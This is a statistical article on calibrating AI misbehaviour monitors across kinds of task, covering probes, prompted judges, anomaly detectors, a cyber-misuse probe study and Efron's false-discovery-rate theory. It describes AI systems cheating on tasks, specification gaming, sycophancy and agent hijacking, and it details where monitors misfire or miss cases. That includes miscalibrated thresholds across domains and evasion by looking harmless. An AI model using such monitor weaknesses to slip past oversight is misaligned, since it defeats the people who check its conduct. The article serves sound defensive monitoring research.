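# Correcting misbehaviour monitors for differences between tasks in their scores and in the rate of misbehaviour

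## How monitors score behaviour, and two ways tasks differ

A misbehaviour monitor is a program that reads an AI system's text, actions or the activity inside its neural network and returns a suspicion score, a number meant to be higher when the system is misbehaving. If the score passes a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, and a person may review the case or the software may block the reply. AI companies run monitors because safety training does not reliably stop a model from helping an attacker or cheating on a task, and because people cannot read every transcript (a record of what a user asked, what the model wrote and which tools it called).

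A single monitor often covers very different tasks. The same model may fix a program for one user, negotiate a price for another and write a murder scene for a third. Bluffing that is normal in a negotiation would be alarming in a bug report. A monitor's domains are kinds of task within which its scores are comparable. Whoever runs the monitor has to choose between one threshold for all domains and a separate threshold for each. Separate thresholds need data from every domain, and some domains have little. Empirical Bayes methods, which estimate prior probabilities from many similar cases or groups at once, might make up for the lack of data, but whether they can depends on what differs between the domains.

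### Three kinds of monitor

The most direct kind of monitor is a second language model, which a developer prompts to look for misbehaviour in the transcript and give a verdict. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 language models in this role on 1,505 cases of misbehaviour, each paired with a benign answer to the same request. Models that missed less misbehaviour tended to flag more of the benign answers. A yes-or-no verdict is a crude score because it has only two values. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, got a finer score from a monitor that checks whether an agent's latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. They took the probability the monitor gave to the word "true" in its conclusion at each step, and used the highest of these as the transcript's score.

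Probes cost far less to run. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text, and a probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained linear probes to detect harmful requests, and each probe's score is a weighted sum of several thousand activations plus a constant. The model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is running the probe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reached accuracy comparable to that of prompted Gemini models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and Google has since put probes for cyber misuse into its Gemini products.

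Prompted models and probes both start from a description or examples of misbehaviour. An anomaly detector needs neither, because it measures how far a new case lies from a trusted set of normal ones. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained one group of names and by a faulty rule when it contained another. They then fitted detectors to normal cases alone. One of their scores, the Mahalanobis distance, is the distance from the average normal case, with each direction scaled by how much normal cases vary along it. Another, the local outlier factor, compares the density of normal cases around the new case with the density around its neighbours. Detection generally worked better on arithmetic than on other subjects, and with one of the two base models it was close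 to chance on many of those subjects. A harmless transcript from an unfamiliar domain is also far from normal, so these scores can mistake a change of task for misbehaviour.

### From a score to an alarm

Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by minimising a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a benign security question. Other weights would have produced a different threshold from the same scores, so *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) treats the threshold as a design choice that authors must report, along with the rule and data used to choose it.

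Measuring a false alarm rate also requires choosing an alarm unit, the unit on which one false alarm is counted, such as a step or a complete output. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studied a monitor that rescores a model's output after each step and raises an alarm the first time the score crosses a threshold. The paper counted false alarms per complete output. Counting per step would have made the same monitor look much better. If each step of a benign task had an independent 1% chance of an alarm, a 50-step task would have about a 40% chance of at least one.

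Once the unit is fixed, four quantities describe how well the alarms work. The false-positive rate is the share of benign cases that raise an alarm. The detection rate, which many papers call recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of misbehaving cases that do. Engineers can measure both on labelled examples, and neither changes when misbehaviour becomes rarer. Precision is the share of alarms that are genuine, and the false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share that are false. Both depend heavily on prevalence, the share of all cases that contain misbehaviour. Bayes' rule gives the connection. With π for prevalence, TPR for the detection rate and FPR for the false-positive rate,

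precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Suppose 1 transcript in 10,000 contains misbehaviour and the monitor has a false-positive rate of 1%. Among a million transcripts, 100 are bad and 999,900 are benign, and the benign ones produce 9,999 false alarms. Even if the monitor catches all 100 bad transcripts, it raises about 100 false alarms for each one it catches, so its precision is about 1%. If it catches only 70, it raises about 143 false alarms for each.

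In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson did this calculation for a medical test and then applied it to computer security. A small computer installation might log a million records a day, of which 20 belong to intrusions. For two in three alarms to be real, even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000. At that false-positive rate, lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% only reduces precision from 66% to 58%. When misbehaviour is rare, precision therefore depends much more on the false-positive rate than on the detection rate.

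A monitor's estimated precision can therefore depend heavily on the prevalence assumed. *StepShield* (2026) tested a language model as a judge of rogue agents and measured a detection rate of 95.4% with 5.6% false positives. At a prevalence of 8.1%, the share of rogue cases in its test set, these rates give a precision of about 60%, which the paper presents as the figure for realistic conditions. If only 1 case in 1,000 were rogue, the same rates would give a precision of less than 2%.

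### Two meanings of "base rate"

Saying that the base rate of anomaly scores differs between coding and fiction can mean that innocent fiction scores higher than innocent code, or that misbehaviour is more common in one domain. The first is a difference in the benign score distribution, the spread of scores when nothing is wrong. The second is a difference in prevalence. They are easy to confuse because both produce more alarms in one domain.

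Benign score distributions do differ, and by a lot. Kramár and colleagues ran their classifiers on four kinds of harmless traffic without changing the threshold or the prompt. These are the false-positive rates for the probe they selected and for two prompted models:

| Classifier | Short coding requests | Very long coding prompts | Short security questions | Long security conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
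| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 6.7% | 11.5% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 14.1% | 19.7% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 6.7% | 13.1% |

Tsatsos found an even wider gap. At one threshold, the linear probes flagged 0% to 3% of everyday instructions and 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Both comparisons use easy prompts and deliberately hard ones, but the effect also appears between two collections of real chatbot conversations that went through the same filters. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set several monitors to flag 1% of benign opening messages from one collection, WildChat. At those thresholds, the monitors flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of messages from the other, LMSYS-Chat. The thresholds lacked what *Beyond AUROC* (2026) calls calibration transfer, the ability to keep the intended false-positive rate on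 different benign traffic.

A change in prevalence does not affect any of these rates, but it does change precision, the share of alarms that are correct. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained to spot hijacked agents catches 77% of attacks and flags 19% of other sessions. By Bayes' rule, its precision is 31% if a tenth of sessions are attacks, 7.6% if 2% are, and 0.4% if 1 in 1,000 are. Abbasi and colleagues also held prevalence at 2% and varied the harmless sessions. Precision was 11.7% against ordinary sessions alone and 3.9% against sessions built to look suspicious. Either difference alone can therefore change precision several-fold.

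Writing Bayes' rule in terms of odds shows why each needs its own correction:

odds that an alarm is genuine = π / (1 − π) × TPR / FPR

Prevalence affects only the first factor, while the benign score distribution affects only the second, through the false-positive rate. Correcting for differences in benign scores means moving the threshold in each domain, or rescaling the scores, until the false-positive rate is the same everywhere. This requires benign examples from each domain, but no knowledge of how common misbehaviour is. Correcting for prevalence means estimating how common misbehaviour is in each domain and requiring a higher score where it is rare.

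Correcting for differences in false-positive rate does not correct for differences in prevalence, or vice versa. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of misbehaviour in each of two domains, and has been adjusted so that its false-positive rate is exactly 1% in both. If prevalence is 1% in the first domain and 0.01% in the second, 48% of alarms are genuine in the first and 0.9% in the second. An analyst who knows the prevalence in every domain but assumes a single false-positive rate will overstate the odds that an alarm is genuine tenfold in a domain where the true rate is ten times the assumed one. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) reweighted each domain to an equal mix of harmful and harmless prompts, and found that prevalence explained only part of the failure of a fixed threshold.

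The detection rate in the odds formula can also vary between domains. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one test set, but the same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another because they received lower scores. Two domains can therefore have the same false-positive rate but different detection rates, and benign examples alone cannot reveal the difference.

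### Ranking a score among benign scores

The simplest correction for the benign score distribution replaces the raw score by its rank. An engineer collects a calibration set, here a set of benign cases kept out of training, and counts how many of them score at least as high as the new case. If there are n calibration cases, the empirical p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

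Statisticians also call this p-value a conformal p-value. If four of 999 benign coding transcripts score at least as high as the new one, p is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. The monitor raises an alarm when p is at or below a chosen level α. *RankShift* (2026), a system that detects unusual changes in databases, uses this formula to set its alerts.

The rule relies on exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration scores and the new benign score are equally likely to occur in any order. A new benign case is then equally likely to land at any rank, so its chance of landing among the top five of 1,000 is 0.5%, and the false-positive rate is at most α. The scores don't have to follow a bell curve or any other known shape, which helps because nobody has a theory of how monitor scores should be distributed. But if the calibration cases are code and the new case is a short story, exchangeability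 fails and the false-positive rate can exceed α.

The natural remedy is to calibrate within each domain, but this takes a lot of data. With n benign examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a domain with 99 examples cannot support a false-positive rate below 1%, and a rate of 0.1% takes at least 999. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that the guarantee holds only on average over all the calibration sets one might have drawn. A company has one set, and if its scores are unusually low, the company will see too many false alarms for as long as it uses that set. They constructed stricter p-values that are valid for, say, 95% of calibration sets, but using them means detecting somewhat less misbehaviour.

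Sharing one calibration set also makes the p-values correlated. The correlation between the p-values of any two benign cases is tiny, but these correlations add up in tests that pool the evidence. Bates and colleagues showed that Fisher's method, a classic test of whether a whole batch is clean, gives a false alarm 20.5% of the time instead of the intended 5% when new cases outnumber calibration cases three to one. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is the standard way to choose a cutoff for a batch of p-values so that the FDR stays below a target. They proved that it still controls the FDR on average despite the correlations.

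Real calibration sets may also contain misbehaviour that nobody noticed. According to *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025), this usually makes the p-values too large, because the hidden bad cases tend to score high and a new case then needs a higher score to get a small p-value. The p-values are too small if the bad cases score lower than benign ones, as they might if an adversary had learned to look harmless.

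The probability that a transcript with a given score is benign is called the local false discovery rate, and calculating it requires both the benign score distribution and the prevalence of misbehaviour. A p-value doesn't take prevalence into account, so a p-value of 0.005 does not mean a 0.5% chance that the transcript is benign. If 1 transcript in 10,000 is bad, most transcripts with a p-value this small are still benign.

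### Why a high AUROC leaves the threshold open

Papers on monitors often sum up performance in one number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) proves that the area equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

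AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any transformation that preserves the order also preserves the AUROC, as *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves. Adding the same constant to every score in the fiction domain leaves the AUROC within fiction unchanged, but a fixed threshold may then flag half of all harmless stories.

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) fitted a probe and a threshold in each of 20 domains and applied them to every other domain, 380 ordered pairs in all. The average AUROC was 0.952 in the original domain and 0.943 in the others. Thresholds set for 5% false positives in the original domain gave a median of 7% in the others, but 26% to 31% at the 95th percentile of pairs. A developer who looked only at the AUROC would have missed this increase in false positives.

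Some researchers call the AUROC misleading whenever the event is rare. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) disagrees, because the AUROC correctly measures how well a model separates the two groups at any prevalence. This seems right, and it fits the hijacking detector of Abbasi and colleagues, which has an AUROC of 0.879 and a precision of 7.6% at a 2% attack rate. Both numbers are accurate, but only the precision shows a reviewer what share of alarms will be real attacks. *PSA*, a post written for alignment researchers, recommends reporting the detection rate at false-positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, because a usable threshold has to lie in that range. This is more informative than an area over all thresholds, but each false-positive rate applies only to the benign traffic it was measured on, so a threshold that gives 1% on chat may give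 10% on fiction.

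## A cyber-misuse probe tested on six kinds of traffic

Reflection AI, which develops the language model Beam, published *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes the Iris Cyber Probe, a monitor meant to detect users asking Beam for help with hacking and Beam giving it. The researchers set the probe's threshold on a mixture of transcripts, aiming for a 5% false-alarm rate. At that threshold, the actual rate ranged from 0.56% to 19.3% across six kinds of benign traffic.

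### From tokens to a transcript score

Beam processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, the probe takes 5,120 activations from one layer of Beam, compresses them to 64 numbers and uses these to update a running memory of the conversation. It then calculates a logit, its estimate of the log-odds that the text is harmful. Because of the running memory, each logit also depends on earlier messages. The probe has about 350,000 adjustable parameters.

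To train and test the probe, the researchers needed to know which parts of each transcript were harmful. A language model split the transcripts into chunks, each a distinct request, action or explanation, and labelled the chunks by answering a fixed set of questions about the company's cyber policy. If the answers left a chunk's status unclear, it got no label. A transcript counts as benign if no chunk is labelled harmful, so every false-positive rate on benign transcripts depends on the language model's labels.

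The probe's score for a whole transcript takes three steps:

1. The score of a chunk, s, is the highest logit of any token in it.
2. The margin of a chunk is m = s − b, where b is a reference threshold. User requests have one reference threshold and the model's own output has another.
3. The score of the transcript is the largest margin of any chunk in it.

The probe flags a transcript if its score is at least δ, an offset shared by all transcripts. The researchers chose δ using 3,846 benign validation transcripts, so that the probe would flag at most 5% of them. They also tried a stricter target of 1%, and the probe then flagged 38 of them. Alarms are counted per transcript because one false alarm can interrupt a harmless session.

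The false positive rate stayed close to the 5% target on new transcripts from the same mixture. The probe flagged 5.44% of 3,454 benign test transcripts, with a standard error of 0.52 percentage points, but this rate is an average over several sources.

### The same threshold on different traffic

The test mixture had four sources: a synthetic campaign of simulated users, deployment data, and conversations from two vendors, Gray Swan and Handshake. Alfano and colleagues then applied the same thresholds to two outside collections. SWE-chat contains real users' sessions with coding agents, and the benign part of CyberSecEval contains harmless security requests that a model might wrongly refuse. The counts in the first four rows below were calculated from the paper's rates and totals.

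| Benign traffic | Cases | Flagged at the 5% setting | Rate ± standard error | Rate at the 1% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic campaign | 1,413 transcripts | 35 | 2.48% ± 0.70 | 0.21% ± 0.15 |
| Deployment data | 1,818 transcripts | 126 | 6.93% ± 0.60 | 1.32% ± 0.27 |
| Gray Swan | 57 transcripts | 11 | 19.30% ± 8.57 | 1.75% ± 1.96 |
| Handshake | 166 transcripts | 16 | 9.64% ± 2.25 | 3.61% ± 1.42 |
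| SWE-chat | 3,217 sessions | 18 | 0.56% ± 0.13 | 0.09% ± 0.05 |
| CyberSecEval | 750 requests | 43 | 5.73% ± 0.85 | 2.00% ± 0.50 |

Some of these differences are well supported. At the 5% setting, the gap between deployment data and the synthetic campaign is almost five times its standard error. SWE-chat is at least four standard errors below each of deployment data, Handshake and CyberSecEval. Handshake and CyberSecEval are each about three standard errors above the synthetic campaign. But the data don't show a clear difference between Handshake, CyberSecEval and deployment data. The table allows fifteen pairwise comparisons, so a gap of only two standard errors could easily be chance.

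Gray Swan has the highest rate but the weakest evidence of a difference from deployment data, with a gap of only 1.4 standard errors. Its standard error is 8.57 points, compared with about 5 if its 57 transcripts were independent. Many of the transcripts are related and tend to raise alarms together, so they carry about as much information as 21 independent ones. All the standard errors are calculated with the threshold fixed, so they leave out the uncertainty from calibrating it on one particular set.

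The gap between deployment data and the synthetic campaign comes from setting one offset for a mixture whose parts have different benign score distributions. Unfamiliar kinds of traffic can't explain the gap, because the four sources in the test mixture were also in the training and validation data.

A long transcript has more chances to raise a false alarm, but length doesn't explain the pattern. SWE-chat sessions run to as many as 1.02 million tokens, while each CyberSecEval case is a single request, and the probe flagged the single requests ten times as often. Subject matter is the likelier cause, since harmless security questions resemble harmful ones and everyday programming mostly doesn't. The other monitors in the paper show the same pattern. Two other probes and three prompted language models flagged between 2.3% and 6.3% of the security requests, but at most 1.6% of the coding sessions.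 (The prompted models scored whole coding sessions, with thresholds of their own.)

Because of these differences, an alarm is stronger evidence of misuse in the synthetic campaign than in deployment data. At the 5% setting, the probe detects 97.8% of harmful transcripts in the synthetic campaign, about 39 times its false-positive rate there. In deployment data it detects 92.5%, about 13 times the false-positive rate. If misuse were equally common in both, an alarm on a synthetic transcript would have three times the odds of being genuine. If 1 in 1,000 transcripts were harmful, 3.8% of alarms would be genuine in the synthetic campaign and 1.3% in deployment data. The actual prevalence is unknown. About 45% of the deployment transcripts in the test set contain harm, which is almost certainly a higher share than in ordinary use.

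Raising the shared offset reduces false alarms everywhere, but it reduces detection more on some traffic than on others. Moving from the 5% setting to the 1% setting cuts detection from 97.8% to 92.1% on the synthetic campaign, and from 92.5% to 72.7% on deployment data. The relative false-positive rates change too. CyberSecEval's rate is about ten times SWE-chat's at the 5% setting and about twenty times at the 1% setting, though the second ratio is based on only three flagged coding sessions. A correction measured at one threshold may therefore be wrong at another.

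### Separate thresholds for requests and replies

Alfano and colleagues do correct for one difference in benign scores, that between what users write and what the model writes. For the 5% setting, they chose a reference threshold for requests that 5% of benign request chunks in the validation data exceeded, and did the same for the model's output, which they call assistance. They then moved both thresholds by the same offset, δ, to reach the target of flagging 5% of benign transcripts. Many pairs of thresholds would meet that target, so they needed the first step to settle on one pair. They did not compare their rule with other ways of choosing.

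Suppose the reference threshold is −2 for requests and −3 for assistance. A request chunk with a logit of −1.5 has a margin of 0.5, and an assistance chunk with the same logit has a margin of 1.5. The assistance chunk is more suspicious because benign assistance rarely scores that high.

On the test set, the probe flagged 10.5% of benign request chunks and 10.9% of benign assistance chunks. Both rates are about double the 5% reference, so the offset evidently lowered both thresholds. The reference thresholds equalise the rates only before the offset is applied, so the close match afterwards suggests that high scores become rarer at a similar rate in both roles.

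The probe flags 21.0% of the benign chunks in harmful transcripts but only 0.80% of the chunks in wholly benign transcripts. At these rates, about 96% of the false alarms on chunks occur in transcripts that also contain real misuse. This is why the probe flags 10.8% of all benign chunks but only 5.4% of benign transcripts, even though one flagged chunk is enough to flag a transcript. When the researchers read some of the flagged benign chunks from harmful transcripts, many appeared to be harmful, so the labels were probably wrong. The match between 10.5% and 10.9% is therefore weak evidence about users who never ask for anything harmful. Comparing the two roles within benign transcripts would be a better test.

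Detection rates can differ even when false-positive rates are equal. At the 5% setting, the probe catches 94.7% of harmful requests and 92.4% of harmful assistance. At the 1% setting, it catches 71.4% and 62.3%. The gap is much wider for some prompted models calibrated in the same way. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash catches 81.3% of harmful requests and 39.4% of harmful assistance at the 5% setting.

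The same method could in principle give each domain its own offset, but this is easier for roles. A chunk's author (user or model) is always known, whereas its domain would have to be inferred. The test set also has plenty of data for each role, with about 21,000 benign request chunks and 71,000 benign assistance chunks. It has only 57 benign transcripts from Gray Swan, too few to certify a low false-positive rate.

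Even with enough data, using the same target for every domain might be a mistake. To flag 5% of SWE-chat sessions, Reflection would have to lower the threshold for ordinary coding, which would produce nine times as many false alarms in traffic where cyber misuse is presumably rare. Choosing a sensible target for each domain requires an estimate of how common misuse is there, which the paper's calibration does not use.

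### Prompted monitors on code, questions and reasoning

The Iris results concern one kind of misuse. AutoMonitor-Bench, the test that Yang and colleagues ran on 22 prompted language models, covers three kinds of misbehaviour across three kinds of task. Of its 3,010 samples, 1,274 are code, 1,182 are question answering and 554 are reasoning problems. The kinds of misbehaviour are safety violations, such as insecure code or answers to harmful requests; sycophancy, where a misleading cue makes the model abandon a correct answer; and specification gaming, where the model exploits a loophole instead of doing the task.

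Yang and colleagues give the full breakdown by task and type for two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B:

| Task and type of misbehaviour | Benign samples | False alarms, 4B | False alarms, 8B | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, safety violations | 488 | 29% | 40% | 59% | 15% |
| Code, specification gaming | 149 | 35% | 47% | 49% | 43% |
| Questions, safety violations | 98 | 51% | 40% | 17% | 17% |
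| Questions, sycophancy | 204 | 5% | 5% | 54% | 60% |
| Questions, specification gaming | 289 | 11% | 13% | 33% | 37% |
| Reasoning, sycophancy | 277 | 6% | 8% | 62% | 53% |

Averaged by task, the 4B model's false-positive rate is 30% on code, 16% on questions and 6% on reasoning. The 8B model's rates are 41%, 15% and 8%. Although these averages differ between tasks, question answering is too broad to serve as a domain here, because the 4B model's rate within it ranges from 5% to 51%. A threshold calibrated on all the questions together would be far too low for some and too high for others.

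These rates are much higher than a monitor would produce on everyday traffic, because each benign answer responds to the same request as a misbehaving one. Some of the false alarms may also be correct, because the answer counted as benign for a harmful question is the one that human raters preferred out of two, and it can still be harmful.

Larger models' false-positive rates also vary by type of misbehaviour. Yang and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-14B for only a verdict. The models' false-positive rates were 47% to 65% on specification gaming and 14% to 25% on sycophancy, and each model's rate was at least twice as high on specification gaming.

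Changing the prompt changes these rates by different amounts, sometimes in opposite directions. When the researchers asked the monitors to quote evidence, GPT-4o-mini's false-positive rate on sycophancy rose from 25% to 55%. DeepSeek-V3's fell from 21% to 15%, while its false-positive rate on safety violations rose from 47% to 69%. A developer who had calibrated a monitor for each domain under the old prompt would have to recalibrate it.

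Retraining has a similar effect. After Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the 4B model on their whole training set, its false-positive rate fell from 29% to 2% on code with safety violations but rose from 6% to 25% on reasoning, which went from having one of the lowest rates of any task to having the highest. The share of specification gaming it missed in code also rose, from 49% to 70%, so fewer false alarms in a domain can also mean that the monitor has become less sensitive there.

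Setting a threshold for each domain would also require a finer score than the yes-or-no verdicts in this test.

### What developers report about production monitors

Papers from Google, Reflection and Anthropic report false alarms by domain in different amounts of detail. Kramár and colleagues at Google give separate rates for coding and security. Their test set has about 33,000 short coding requests but probably only 61 long security conversations, because every rate in the paper for those conversations is a multiple of 1/61. If so, the selected probe's 11.5% rate on them represents 7 false alarms. The difference between coding and security is still clear, but the difference between the 11.5% for long security conversations and the 6.7% for short security questions could be chance.

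According to the paper's list of data splits, the validation data used to set Google's threshold contained no benign security questions, so the higher false-alarm rates on them appeared only in testing. Kramár and colleagues consider occasional false alarms on such questions acceptable, so they might have tolerated unequal rates anyway.

Anthropic's figures are for all traffic together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that guards Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a month-long trial on production traffic, a probe passed about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The 0.05% includes any correct refusals, so it is not quite a false-positive rate. The paper reports that the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often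 than the classifiers it was compared with, but gives no number.

An overall refusal rate of 0.05% can hide a high rate in a small domain. If benign chemistry and biology questions made up 1% of traffic and received all the refusals, the system would refuse 5% of them.

Cunningham and colleagues also show that a refusal rate measured on one collection only loosely predicts the rate in production. They set two earlier systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. In their first week of production, one refused 0.073% of queries and the other 0.038%. The systems guarded different Claude models, so their traffic may also have differed. None of the three papers describes a separate threshold for each domain.

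## Brain scans and the theory of separate false discovery rates

Statisticians have also had to choose between one threshold and several. *Simultaneous Inference* (Efron, 2008) examines this choice using brain scans of twelve children, six of them dyslexic. The scans measured how fluid diffuses at 15,443 locations in the brain, and a z-value for each location compares the dyslexic children with the others. Where the two groups do not differ, the z-value should follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Such a location is a null case, the counterpart of a benign transcript. A location where the groups really differ is non-null.

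Efron first applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to all the locations together, with a target FDR of 10%. This gave 198 findings, all with z-values of at least 3.02, and nine of them were in the back half of the brain. When he ran the procedure on each half separately, the cutoff in the front half fell to 2.69, which gave 281 findings, and the back half had none.

The standard normal curve puts about 0.126% of null cases at 3.02 or above, which is 19.5 out of 15,443. Dividing that by the 198 findings gives 9.9%, just under the target. But each half of the brain holds about half the locations, so chance alone should produce about 9.8 high z-values in each. The front half has 189, so roughly 5% of its findings are false. The back half has nine, no more than chance would produce. The pooled figure of 10% averages about 5% in the front and about 100% in the back, so the pooled cutoff was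 too strict for the front half and too lenient for the back.

### The two-groups model

The theory behind these calculations is the two-groups model, which Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, set out for studies that test thousands of genes at once. Each case is null with probability p0 and non-null with probability p1 = 1 − p0, so p1 is the prevalence. The density of a distribution at z measures how often scores close to z occur. If null cases have density f0(z) and non-null cases have density f1(z), the density of all cases together is

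f(z) = p0 × f0(z) + p1 × f1(z)

The null cases contribute the first term. By Bayes' rule, the local false discovery rate, or chance that a case with score z is null, is therefore

fdr(z) = p0 × f0(z) / f(z)

The tail version covers every case that scores z or higher. With F0(z) for the share of null cases that score at least z, and F(z) for the share of all cases that do,

Fdr(z) = p0 × F0(z) / F(z)

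The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sets p0 to 1, which is conservative. It replaces F(z) with the observed share of cases at z or above, and chooses the lowest cutoff at which the ratio does not exceed the target.

The tail rate is the average of the local rate over cases beyond the cutoff. Since the local rate normally falls as scores get more extreme, cases right at the cutoff are more likely to be null than the average case beyond it. In a study of 6,033 genes in men with and without prostate cancer, Efron found the local rate was about twice the tail rate at the extremes.

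That study also shows that the local fdr can be estimated without knowing f1, the density of the non-null cases. Seventeen genes had z-values between 3.1 and 3.3, where the null curve gives an expected count of 2.68, so the local fdr is about 2.68/17, or 0.16. (A smoothed estimate gives 0.24.) The denominator is the number of genes observed in that range, which can be counted without knowing f1.

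Even an accurate local fdr can leave most real effects undetected. Efron estimated p0 at 0.93, which implies about 422 non-null genes, but only 51 genes had a local fdr of 0.2 or less. Most of the other non-null genes had z-values that were also common among null genes.

### The separate-class theorem

Efron then let the cases fall into classes, such as the front and back of the brain, each with its own p0, f0 and f1. The statistician can see which class a case belongs to, but not whether it is null. The theorem that connects the separate and pooled rates is

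fdr_A(z) = fdr(z) × π_A0(z) / π_A(z)

Here fdr_A(z) is the local fdr within class A, and fdr(z) is the local fdr for all cases pooled. The denominator, π_A(z), is the share of class A among all cases with score z. The numerator, π_A0(z), is its share among the null cases with that score. (In this formula π stands for the share of a class, not for prevalence.)

The proof takes a few lines. Let I be the event that a case is null. Then fdr_A(z) is P(I | A, z) and fdr(z) is P(I | z), so

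fdr_A(z) / fdr(z) = P(I | A, z) / P(I | z)

= P(I and A | z) / [P(A | z) × P(I | z)]

= P(A | I, z) / P(A | z)

= π_A0(z) / π_A(z)

If class A's share of all cases at some score is larger than its share of the null cases at that score, the surplus must be non-null, and class A's local fdr is lower than the pooled one. The same formula holds for tail rates. In the brain data, the front half has 50% of the null cases beyond 3.02 if the null scores in both halves follow the standard normal curve, but it has 189 of the 198 findings, or 95.5%. Multiplying the pooled rate of 9.9% by 0.50/0.955, or 0.52, gives 5.2% for the front half, which agrees with the direct count.

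The theorem covers differences in both prevalence and the null distribution. If non-null cases are more common in class A, the class makes up a larger share of all high scores and its local fdr falls. If its null cases score higher, the class also makes up a larger share of the null cases among high scores, which pushes its local fdr back up.

Efron shows the effect of prevalence alone with the example of a gene whose local fdr is 0.40 in a study where 90% of genes are null. If earlier research had put this gene's chance of being null at 50%, its local fdr would be 0.069.

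π_A(z) is easy to estimate because it takes only scores and class labels. Efron sorted the z-values into bins, calculated the front half's share of each bin and fitted a smooth curve. π_A0(z) is much harder to estimate because nobody observes which cases are null.

### Estimating the null from the data

The counts of 198, 281 and zero all assume that null locations follow the standard normal curve in both halves of the brain, but the data contradict this. Almost all z-values near 0 should come from null locations, so if the null distribution were the same in both halves, the front half's share of locations should be constant near 0. Instead, it rose steadily with z. The whole distribution of z-values was also about 0.35 lower in the back half than in the front.

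Efron therefore estimated an empirical null for each half by fitting a normal curve to the central bulk of its z-values. This relies on what he calls the zero assumption, that most z-values near 0 come from null cases. Because the logarithm of a normal density is a parabola, one way to fit the curve is to fit a parabola to the logarithm of the histogram near its centre. The fitted parabola gives the mean and standard deviation, and its height gives an estimate of p0.

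The estimated null distribution was N(0.06, 1.09²) for the front half, meaning a normal curve with mean 0.06 and standard deviation 1.09, and N(−0.29, 1.01²) for the back half. The estimates of p0 were 0.97 for the front and 1.00 for the back. With these curves, about 83% of null locations with a z-value of 3 lie in the front half, instead of 50%. The numerator of the theorem is then almost as large as the denominator, and the correction for z-values of 3 or more is only about 0.94. Most of the front half's excess of high z-values comes from the shift and extra width of its null distribution.

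This also weakens the 281 findings. About 28 null locations in the front half would exceed 2.69 under the standard normal curve, but about 59 would under the fitted curve. The estimated FDR of the same findings is therefore about 21%, twice the target.

Dividing the brain more finely removes all the findings in one region. When Efron plotted the z-values against distance from the back of the brain, they formed a wave that peaked near 65, and most of the 198 pooled findings lay near the peak. But a separate analysis of the 1,956 locations at distances 60 to 69 found nothing. Their empirical null was N(0.65, 1.44²), so a z-value of 3 is only 1.6 standard deviations above the null mean, and about one null location in twenty would reach it.

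Efron offers two explanations for the crest. The scanner may read too high in that region, or dyslexic children may really differ from the others at every location there. We cannot tell which is right from the z-values alone, because both would shift the whole distribution. An empirical null treats whatever is common in a class as normal and picks out only exceptions, so it would also hide misbehaviour common to most transcripts in a monitor's domain. We need outside evidence to distinguish a faulty instrument from a widespread effect, such as scans of the same children on another machine.

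Nobody knows which locations really differ, so the brain data cannot show which analysis is right. They show that the results depend heavily on the choice of classes. The front half has hundreds of findings under one null distribution, but those findings are far less convincing under another. Efron placed the line between front and back simply to put about half the locations on each side.

Other data sets are just as sensitive to the choice of null. In a study of 3,226 genes in breast cancer patients, Efron got 107 discoveries with the standard normal null and none with an empirical null. In a study of 7,680 genes in men with and without HIV, the empirical null raised the number of discoveries from 22 to 180, because the central peak was narrower than theory predicts.

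Efron lists several reasons why the theoretical curve can fail. The measurements may not be normally distributed, or unrecorded differences between patients, such as age, may affect some genes more than others. Correlation between patients' measurements also breaks the theory, and correlation between genes can widen or narrow the observed null distribution even when every null z-value individually follows the theoretical curve.

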